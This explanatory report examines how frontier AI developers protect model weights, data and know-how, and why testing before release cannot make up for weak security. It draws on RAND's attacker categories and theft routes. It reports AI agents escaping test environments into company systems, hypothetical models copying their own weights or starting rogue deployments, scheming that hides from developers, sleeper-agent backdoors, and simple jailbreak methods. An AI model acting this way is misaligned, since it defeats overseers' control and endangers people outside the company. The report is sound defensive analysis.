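# How AI developers secure their own systems, and how that security works alongside testing before release

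## What does an AI developer have to protect, and what do tests before release check?

An AI developer's security protects its models, and the data, code, computers and knowledge behind them, from people who would steal, alter or misuse them. It matters most at the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models existing when they are developed. Before outside users get a new model, these companies test it for dangerous abilities (pre-deployment testing). Afterwards, they watch how people use it to detect and stop misuse (product monitoring). Both activities deal with models that the developer is offering, or about to offer, to customers, whereas security deals with access that the developer never meant to give, which someone can gain long before the public has heard of the model.

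### What there is to steal or spoil

An AI developer produces the things it has to protect at successive stages of making a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes these stages. Workers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and audio. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then run for weeks or months, adjusting the strength of the connections inside a neural network until it has learned the patterns in the data. These connection strengths are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Pre-training produces a "base model", which post-training refines with further examples and feedback. Engineers finally combine the refined model with a chat interface, filters and other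 software to make a product.

The final weights are the obvious target for a thief, but other versions of the model are also worth stealing. A base model has much of the finished model's knowledge and lacks the refusals that post-training adds. Researchers also keep versions without safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and account bans that stop a model from helping with harmful requests) to learn what the model can do without them. A thief who took one of those versions would have no safeguards to remove. An opinion column, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, treats unreleased models as a more serious target than public ones. Unreleased models include future products still under test and specialised models that speed up AI research.

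Training data is also an asset, but a less exclusive one, because much of it comes from public web pages or commercial sellers. Source code and algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build, are harder to contain. Anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many company projects, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Know-how can also leak through conversations. In 2023 an intruder in OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed design details of its AI systems, and in October 2026 US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

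Developers also have to protect things that can give access to other systems. These include credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, and test environments, the closed-off computers on which developers try out a model. A flaw in a test environment can give access to the systems around it. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) got from a test into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

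AI developers have to protect user data because customers paste confidential material into AI services. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent roughly two million prompts to widely used services, each containing unique web addresses and decoy login details. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that outsiders visited the addresses and used the logins. Some of the fault lay with marketplace firms that run models for others, so the results don't reflect the security of frontier developers alone.

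### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists distinguish three properties that an attacker can destroy. One is confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read or copy an asset. In a widely cited study of the theft of model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and the copies could not be recalled. It cites a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

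Integrity means that nobody has altered a model, its data or its test results without authorisation. The Cipher Brief's column gives the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers built as a laboratory demonstration to appear harmless in evaluations and behave maliciously later. A saboteur with access to the training process might plant the same kind of behaviour, and the model would still pass the developer's tests.

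Availability means that authorised people can use the asset when they need it. An attacker who disables the servers behind a popular model cuts off every customer at once, without copying any files. Availability also conflicts with confidentiality. Weights would be safest on a machine with no connection to anything, but customers expect an answer within seconds at any hour. RAND treats this need to be online as a hard constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate a model. Under the strictest protection RAND describes, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to repair a critical fault in the live service.

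### One model in five places

RAND names five environments in which a model needs protection, and a single model can pass through all of them. It starts in training, where the weights change constantly, the developer's machines hold unfinished versions, and nobody outside the company uses the model yet.

The research environment comes next. Staff fine-tune the trained model, meaning they train it further on smaller, more specific datasets, and study the resulting variants. RAND leaves out research on small models because a thief would not be after those. Pre-deployment testing normally happens in this period. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so they test the model repeatedly while it is still changing.

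The developer's own staff and systems may then use the model internally, for programming for example, often before any release. Bengio and colleagues single out internally used systems as a gap in what the public and policymakers know about how companies safeguard and evaluate their models. Monitoring that a company has built for customer accounts does not automatically cover its own engineers.

Public access is the stage most people have seen. Customers send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), while the weights stay on the developer's servers. RAND also includes APIs that return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, and APIs that let customers fine-tune their own version of the model. Product monitoring happens at this stage because every request passes through machines the developer controls.

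Lastly, the developer may install the model at a customer's site, where the customer runs it on its own computers. The safety of the weights then depends on the customer's physical security and staff, and the developer sees how people use the model only as far as its agreement with the customer allows.

### What testers and monitors look for

Much pre-deployment testing is red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries and try to get dangerous or forbidden behaviour out of a model. The US government helped to settle what they should look for when, on 21 July 2023, it announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, 2023, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Under the commitments, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), testers should examine whether a model lowers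 the barriers to making biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. They should also examine whether it can copy itself, whether it produces bias and discrimination, and what it can do with tools, including controlling physical systems.

Testers also probe the model's safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request so that the model complies with something it would normally refuse. Bengio and colleagues describe some simple methods, such as putting the request in Morse code, writing it in a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions and asking them in separate conversations. One crowd-sourced effort gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Test results can change what a company releases. In 2025, several developers released models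 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

Product monitoring checks a system while people are using it. A developer can screen what users type and what the model answers, watch the computations inside the model, and read its "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that many models write before replying. When something looks wrong, the developer can log the exchange, block an answer, close the account or shut the system down. Bengio and colleagues consider such measures effective against many unintended harms. They are weaker against people who deliberately try to defeat them, and some forms of misuse are difficult to detect.

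Tests before release do not check the developer's own defences, though the term "security testing" can suggest that they do. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House's summary of the 2023 promises, uses the term for testing AI systems before release to guard against risks that include biosecurity and cybersecurity. But testing whether a model can help somebody break into a network does not show whether somebody can break into the developer's network and reach the model.

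The full text of the commitments treats testing and security separately. In the first commitment, under "Safety", the companies promised to red-team all major public releases of new models within scope. In the third, under "Security", they promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" by limiting access to employees whose job requires it, running a programme to detect insider threats (people with legitimate access who steal, leak, misuse or sabotage), and storing and using the weights in a suitably secure environment. Because the testing commitment applied to releases and the security commitment covered the time before them, a company could fulfil one and neglect the other. Both applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and both were voluntary and created no new legal obligation.

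### Why the weights come first

The companies singled out weights in 2023, and RAND did the same a year later, partly because weights are the end product of the computing power, data and methods that went into training, all gathered in one file or set of files. Reproducing them without stealing them would require all of these, but a thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the developer fixed before training began. The thief may even be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

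In figures from 2024, RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or at most about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words. RAND prints a figure of that size as the price of a single word, but this contradicts its own conversion of three words to four tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

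Training has become more expensive since then, though how much more depends on what is counted. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the same range for the models of 2026, based partly on a consultancy's estimates, and adds that a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend measured by the research group Epoch AI continues. A scenario model in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes that a run in 2026 costs about $1.5 billion. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, refers to billions in investment.

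Company accounts do not settle how much it costs to train one model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), but that sum includes serving customers as well as training. Hundreds of millions of dollars for one model looks like the safest estimate. A thief also saves less by stealing an older model, so the newest weights are the most worth stealing. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that in 2026 a developer could replicate, for single-digit millions, a model that had cost tens of millions to train in 2023.

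RAND's other reason for focusing on weights is that a company can protect them more easily than some other assets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so transferring them is easier to notice or block than transferring a short document. Few people need to read them in full, because most work with a model only requires sending it inputs and receiving outputs, and a developer can allow that through an interface that makes copying difficult. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. This reason concerns what a company can defend rather than what is most valuable, and RAND acknowledges that code, data and architecture need protection too.

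The case for guarding weights assumes that the developer keeps them private. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. RAND points out that securing particular copies then has no value, since protecting the developer's own servers no longer keeps the model from anyone. The company still has to protect user data, credentials and unpublished research, and its customers still need to know that the copy they run is genuine. But it cannot take the weights back, so RAND wants the decision to publish to depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

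## Why can tests before release not make up for weak security?

Many frontier developers have published safety policies that centre on release. Under these policies, the developer tests the model and checks that its safeguards and security are good enough before giving customers access. In January 2025 METR, an American nonprofit whose earlier work had focused on such tests, argued that for powerful models this check comes too late.

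METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a company can harm people who are not its customers merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards, and run clinical trials of medical devices before selling them. This works well because the customer is the person most at risk, so hardly anyone is in danger before the first sale. Testing before release would suit AI too if its dangers came mainly from malicious customers or mass adoption.

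METR describes three ways a model could lead to harm before its release. Somebody could steal the model, or the know-how to build one like it, and use it to do harm. Employees could secretly misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals its developers never intended, for example by sabotaging further research, copying its own weights to machines outside the company, or persuading or coercing people into helping it. METR thinks this last kind of harm could begin while the model is still in training. A test in the final weeks before release would come too late to prevent any of these harms.

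METR compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before deployment. It wants the same security only from developers of models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. The argument therefore depends on the claim that models have such abilities, or soon will.

### A trained model stays stealable

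Much of METR's argument depends on a footnote about reversibility. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it off the public service, and can stop employees from misusing it by ending internal use. But if the developer stops training a model because of safety concerns, the weights it has already produced are still on its machines. Anyone who gains access to those machines can copy the weights, even if the developer never resumes training or sells access to the model.

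Suppose a model does badly in its tests and the developer decides not to release it. That decision prevents customers from misusing the model, but it does not protect against theft, and the bad results mean that this is one of the models a thief could do the most damage with. The developer could delete the weights to end the risk of a later theft, but it would lose everything it had spent on training, and any copy that someone had already stolen would still exist.

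A developer cannot recall or repair a stolen or leaked copy of a model. Bengio and colleagues note that a company can fix a flaw for every user at once while the model runs on the company's own servers, but cannot make people who hold their own copies accept the fix.

### What a thief's copy leaves behind

Tests of safeguards measure how well trained refusals, filters and account bans together prevent misuse by a customer. But the filters are separate software on the developer's servers, and the bans apply only to the developer's accounts, so neither would stop a thief who runs the model's weights on other computers.

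Stolen weights retain the model's trained refusals, but the thief can retrain the model to remove them. Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, gave this as a reason for guarding weights when it updated its safety policy, writing that access to them "allows removal of most safeguards". Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to be careful.

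Researchers cannot easily study stolen frontier models. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights (the Meta and Mistral cases that RAND counts were leaks). But anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in much the same position as a thief, so those models are a fair substitute. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to undo the safeguards of 21 open-weight models. They succeeded with all of them, and the models kept most of their general abilities. Five of the models had extra protection that other researchers had designed to withstand such tampering, and that failed too. All 21 models were small, so the result may not apply exactly to frontier models.

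However, some evidence suggests that protections can survive hostile retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering the training data in advance to remove text on certain biology topics that are useful for both medicine and weapons, so that the model never learns the dangerous answers. The resulting model kept its general abilities and withstood hostile retraining on up to 300 million tokens. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as ten times more effective against hostile retraining than defences added after training, though they warn that it can also remove useful abilities. They also report that OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques in open-weight models it released in 2025 and that, according to OpenAI, hostile retraining did not raise those models to its threshold for high capability.

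Filtering would make a stolen model less harmful, but only in the subjects the developer left out. A company would probably struggle to do this for cyberattacks, for example, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, and customers pay for that skill.

Testers can get a reasonable picture of what a thief would have on the first day by measuring what a model can do with its refusals removed. If they measure how reliably the finished product refuses, they learn only about that product. Even results from testing without refusals can go out of date, because a thief could train the model further and give it new tools without anybody knowing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts both among the changes after which a model needs testing again. More broadly, Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators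 test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings in which testers try the model.

### Harm from inside the company

An employee may be able to misuse a model without stealing it or defeating its safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, published in July 2026, points to the versions without safeguards that researchers use in their tests. Even if the tests before release found the public version safe, someone with access to one of these other versions could use it for a large cyberattack, or could hijack a well-behaved model and have it send its own weights to a foreign government.

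The article followed an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not even passengers. METR's contrast with ordinary products also applies here. When a carmaker tests a prototype on a closed track, an accident generally stays on the track, but a model connected to a network can affect people elsewhere.

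METR has since tried to measure the danger from models that companies use internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly rather than tied to releases. It asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

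This is a judgement about what could have happened, and METR did not report any such deployment. The companies could also redact their own information or drop out without explanation, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. If these omissions biased the published account, they probably made it less critical.

### Five paths to harm and three layers of protection

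The table below covers METR's three dangers, plus customers who misuse a released product and saboteurs who tamper with a model. "Monitoring" includes product monitoring and similar checks on employees and internal agents, where a company has them. Watching the network for intruders counts as security.

| Path to harm | Testing before release | Security | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside user** asks the product for dangerous help | Can find dangerous abilities and weak refusals in time to fix them. Cannot cover every request that people will invent. | Can keep attackers from switching off the filters. Cannot stop a harmful request from a legitimate account. | Can block answers and close accounts. Cannot catch every user who disguises the purpose. |
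| **Thief** copies the weights | Can show how dangerous a copy would be. Cannot prevent the copying. | Can prevent, slow or detect the copying. Cannot recall a copy. | Cannot see what the thief does with the model on other computers. |
| **Insider** misuses the model at work | Can warn the developer which abilities staff could abuse. Cannot prevent misuse that happens before the test, or with a version that lacks safeguards. | Can limit who uses which version. Cannot shut out everyone whose job requires access. | Can detect misuse if it covers internal accounts. Cannot help if it covers only customers. |
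| **Saboteur** alters the model, its data or its test results | Can expose a clumsy change. Cannot be relied on to find one designed to stay hidden. | Can restrict and record changes. Cannot rule out tampering by a trusted person. | Can pick up strange behaviour later. Cannot undo harm that the change has already caused. |
| **The model itself** acts against its developer's intentions | Can provoke some of this behaviour in a trial. Cannot prevent harm during training or earlier internal use. | Can limit what the model can reach. Cannot guarantee that a capable model will find no way out. | Can stop an agent in the middle of a task. Cannot easily spot sabotage that looks like ordinary work. |

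Security also has a gap, shown in the first row, because a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell dangerous answers to any paying customer. For theft, testing only provides information and monitoring detects nothing, so almost all of the protection has to come from security.

### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how this limits what testing can achieve. Suppose a model has a 4% chance each year of causing serious harm through outside misuse, a 3% chance through theft and a 1% chance through misuse by an insider, for a total yearly risk of 8%. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

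The developer now tests the model and improves its safeguards until the risk from outside misuse falls by 90%, from 4% to 0.4%. The total risk falls to 0.4 + 3 + 1 = 4.4%, and nearly all of it now comes from theft (3%) and insider misuse (1%). Even perfect testing and safeguards would only bring the total down to 4%. If the developer also improves its security so that the risk of theft falls from 3% to 1%, the total drops to 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.4%.

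In these numbers, security becomes the better investment only after testing. On its own, the same improvement in security would have reduced the total from 8% to 6%, which is less than testing achieved. After testing, better security reduces the total by 2 percentage points, while removing the remaining outside misuse would reduce it by 0.4.

Adding the three risks gives 8%, slightly too high. If they were independent, the chance of at least one of them in the first year would be 1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99), or about 7.8%. A bigger concern is that they may not be independent. Someone blocked by good safeguards may decide to steal the model instead, in which case reducing the 4% risk would increase the 3% risk. The thief may also be an insider, and tighter limits on access would then reduce two of the risks at once.

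The example also makes simplifications that matter more to a real decision than its arithmetic does. It treats all harms as equally bad, although a hostile state with a complete copy of the model could do far more harm than a customer who gets one dangerous answer. It counts each year separately, although a stolen copy remains usable in every later year. It leaves out sabotage, the model's own actions and the cost of the protections.

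### What tests still do for security

METR calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure" and accepts that testing can prevent many harms, including cybercrime committed through a public service and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. But it complains that other measures have had far less attention.

Tests also help security directly. Strong protection is expensive and slows people down, so developers need to know which models require it. Several companies have rules that require them to strengthen security after certain test results. Without tests, they would have to guess which models are dangerous or guard every model as if it were the most dangerous one.

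The problem with this reply is that security takes time to build. According to Bengio and colleagues, a company could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would probably take years. A company that gets a test result a few weeks before release cannot finish that work in time, and the weights would be exposed while the work went on. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do, to secure the weights they have before building more powerful ones, and to avoid building models that their protections cannot handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before a model goes into widespread internal use.

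UK AISI likewise favours testing at intervals throughout a model's life. One such time would be when a model in training overtakes the best existing models on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. That seems sensible, because general benchmarks take less work than tests for dangerous abilities and can help developers decide when to begin those tests.

### Testing during training

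By July 2026 some evaluators wanted to start outside testing during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. In the same article, some outside testers reported having days with a model where they used to have weeks, often through a single connection shared with other testers, which limited how much they could ask.

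Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains what a test of the final version might miss. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. Signs of scheming might appear midway through training and then disappear, either because the model gets better at hiding it or because further training removes only the visible signs. Apollo proposes that outsiders examine unfinished versions of the model and its training data. They would also review records of how the developer responded to problems, since repeatedly training away alarming behaviour may only make the model look better.

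Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody yet knows how to test for it properly, even with perfect access. It argues that the possibility alone justifies starting assessments during training, but it intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. Its argument about delays is more convincing, because tests of the final version hold up the release, whereas outsiders can study a training run while it is going on.

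Developers have begun to accept some of this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. It also warns that this commitment may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 16 November, announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

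Earlier tests would give a developer more time to strengthen its security, but the developer would still have to do that work. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter test environments and monitoring all help, but that it is still hard to build an environment that can contain something much smarter than its builders.

Testing during training also creates a security problem, because outsiders have to see some of the company's most sensitive material. Apollo Research thinks that developers can protect large files, such as training data, by keeping all the work on their own machines and restricting how much data can leave. A few sentences about how a model works are harder to contain, because an evaluator who has read them can remember them and repeat them elsewhere. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

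## Who could steal a frontier model, and by what routes?

Besides evaluators who break confidentiality agreements, the people who could take something from an AI developer range from hobbyists to intelligence services. A defence that stops a hobbyist may barely slow an intelligence service, so a developer has to decide whom it is defending against before it can judge whether its protection is good enough. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* gives developers a scale of attackers, lists the routes they might take, and estimates who could manage each one.

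### Five categories of attacker

The scale rates operations rather than people, by operational capacity from OC1 to OC5. Each level describes how much staff, time and money go into one attempt, and what the attacker has at the start. The figures are rough upper limits.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No tools in place, no access | A hobbyist hacker |
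| **OC2:** professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access | A professional hacker working alone |
| **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, legitimate access | A famous criminal hacker group, or a disgruntled employee |
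| **OC4:** standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation |
| **OC5:** top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | One of the few operations that a leading state cares about most |

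The same country can appear in both of the top two categories, OC4 and OC5, depending on how badly it wants something. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A hundred at the full OC4 budget would cost about $1 billion, which these states can easily afford. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and American spy agencies carried out 231 such operations in 2011. A company with a valuable model can hardly assume that it is too unimportant to be the target of an OC4 operation, although OC5 operations are much rarer.

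Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3 alongside criminal groups. A senior researcher may have no hacking skills and no budget, but can already open files that a criminal group would need months to reach. *Securing AI Model Weights* puts the two together because defending against either costs about the same, although the protections only partly overlap.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how developers could protect their know-how, reprints the definitions word for word.

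### Thirty-eight routes in nine groups

An attack vector is one way of getting closer to a protected asset. RAND lists 38 that could help someone steal a model's weights, and the vast majority have worked against real targets. When the researchers found no public evidence that a vector had been used, they kept it only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said they knew of cases that remain secret.

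Four of the nine groups are familiar forms of hacking. In the first, attackers exploit flaws in software to make a computer run commands that its owner never approved. The WannaCry attack did this to 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In the second, they use somebody else's password or digital key. Hackers reached user credentials at the storage company Dropbox in 2012 because an employee had reused a password leaked from LinkedIn.

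Attackers can also defeat the system that controls access. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company whose certificates vouched for the identity of websites, and produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Attackers can also avoid the main defences by finding a copy or an entrance that the security team has overlooked. For example, someone stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept the personal data of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. An AI developer could similarly lose a model through versions left over from training, or through a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete.

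Another group of attacks exploits the software used to build and run AI, or the model itself. It includes distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs, and model extraction, which means working out the weights from a large number of answers. An attack similar to extraction worked earlier on mobile phones. An algorithm that authenticated phones on the GSM network contained a secret key, and people could recover the key by running the algorithm repeatedly, although its designers had meant to prevent this.

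The other four groups go beyond what most people would call hacking:

- **Unusual access to data or networks.** Attackers tap cables, get across the gap to computers with no internet connection, or pick up the sounds and signals that equipment gives off. The CIA once listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.
- **Physical access.** Attackers get to the machines in person, by trickery or by force. People posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.
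- **Supply chains.** Attackers compromise a supplier and reach the real target through it. The thieves who exposed the financial information of 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, came in through a heating and air-conditioning contractor.
- **Human intelligence.** Attackers bribe, threaten or persuade people, or plant their own. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, after Cuba recruited her on the strength of her opposition to American policy in Central America.

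According to RAND, recruiting an insider is easier than most people imagine because the recruiter does not have to admit to working for a foreign state. The recruiter can appeal to an employee's existing beliefs, for example by presenting the leak as a way to make companies more open or to slow down AI. The employee may never learn who received the files. Such routes matter even more for stealing know-how, which people can pass on in conversation, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked them first.

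A network kept separate from the internet can still connect to it by accident, and an attacker could wait for that to happen. Many secret government networks run automatic tests for such contact, and one expert told the researchers that accidental connections occurred about 300 times a year.

The routes are so different that even very strong protection against one does little against the others. Excellent protection against software flaws, for example, would not have stopped the janitors at the bank.

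### How the experts scored the routes

To estimate which attackers could use which routes, the researchers interviewed 32 experts (the study's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more had previously worked at such organisations. Six came from government national security work, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on provisional scores, and some met in workshops to debate them.

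Each score runs from 1 to 5 and stands for the chance that a single operation succeeds. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80%. These eight vectors show the range:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
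| Access to zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising suppliers' services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Extracting weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Taking over a facility by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community knows about, so no fix exists. RAND treats having one and having dozens as separate attack vectors because they call for different defences. Monitoring software may catch an intruder who has two zero-days, but an intruder with fifty can use some of them against the monitoring software. A single zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million, but some states get them in bulk. China, for instance, requires people who find such flaws to tell the state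 before they tell the vendor.

A high score can overstate the risk of theft, because "success" means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights, and a real theft would usually take several such steps. If a theft needed three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, it would succeed only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the most widely available protections, unless the vector is about defeating one particular defence. A frontier developer should be harder to steal from than such a company.

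A low score can understate the overall risk of theft, because it describes one attempt by one attacker. If ten groups acting independently each had a 10% chance of success, which would earn each the lowest score, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed more about the three weaker categories of attacker than about states. They also increasingly agreed that insiders, whether careless or malicious, are a major source of risk and deserve a major effort. They disagreed sharply about side-channel attacks, which exploit the signals that equipment gives off, and about access to large numbers of zero-days. Some thought extracting weights from a model's answers was very easy, while others thought it obviously infeasible. A score of 2 or 3 for one of these disputed routes may therefore be a midpoint between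 two opposing views that neither side would accept.

### Routes that only states are likely to use

RAND counts eight vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table of scores contains nine that fit this description:

- deliberate weaknesses hidden in encryption or access-control products
- extraction of the weights from a model's answers
- side-channel attacks
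- defeating the digital locks, cameras and alarms that guard a building
- breaking into specially protected hardware
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover
- getting an agent hired
- gaining financial or legal leverage over the company itself, for example as an investor

The difference may come from the military takeover, the only vector that scores above 1 for OC5 alone. Without it, eight are left.

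A company that prepares only for criminals and its own staff has little reason to buy protection against any of these methods, so it could meet its own standards and still be vulnerable to a state. Getting an agent hired is fairly ordinary compared with several of the others. A state can train people for technical careers long before it has chosen a target, because many companies look for similar qualities in candidates. The study's example is Marcus Klingberg, who passed information about chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union while he was deputy head of Israel's biological research institute.

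An attack called "infeasible" here may still have up to a one-in-five chance of success, because the lowest score covers that range. Experts thought a criminal group would probably fail with any of the nine vectors, but might succeed with a great deal of luck or an unusual contact.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores are informed opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but silence on a score could mean either agreement or a lack of interest. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and the researchers set the final scores by judging where the centre of opinion lay, not by calculating an average.

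Putting all attackers on one scale also hides differences within each category. Each score reflects whichever member of the category is best at that particular attack. In OC3, that could be a hacker gang for one row and a member of staff for the next, so the column describes a combination of strengths that perhaps no real attacker has. The category was useful to RAND for working out how much protection a company needs against the whole group, but it would poorly describe any single adversary.

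Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to judging attackers' abilities, and it affects the attackers who matter most. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A count of known attacks would therefore understate what states can do. Interviews with people who have seen classified cases are probably the best substitute available, although outsiders cannot check their accounts.

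RAND gives further reasons its estimates may be too low. States probably have methods that no outside expert has heard of. They also reuse their tools, so a flaw that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to find or buy may cost a state almost nothing to exploit again. And the analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect the weights from its own government if that government was willing to use its legal and police powers to get them.

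I would therefore put considerable weight on the scores for OC1 to OC3, where the evidence is public and the experts agreed, and treat the two right-hand columns as rough minimums.

### Stronger tools for weaker attackers

The five categories are based on people, time and money because serious attacks used to depend on skilled human work, which was scarce. AI can now do some of that work. If one person with $1,000 can direct a model that hacks as well as several professionals, that person has an OC1 budget but capabilities beyond OC1. Security levels matched to these categories would then protect a company from fewer attackers than intended.

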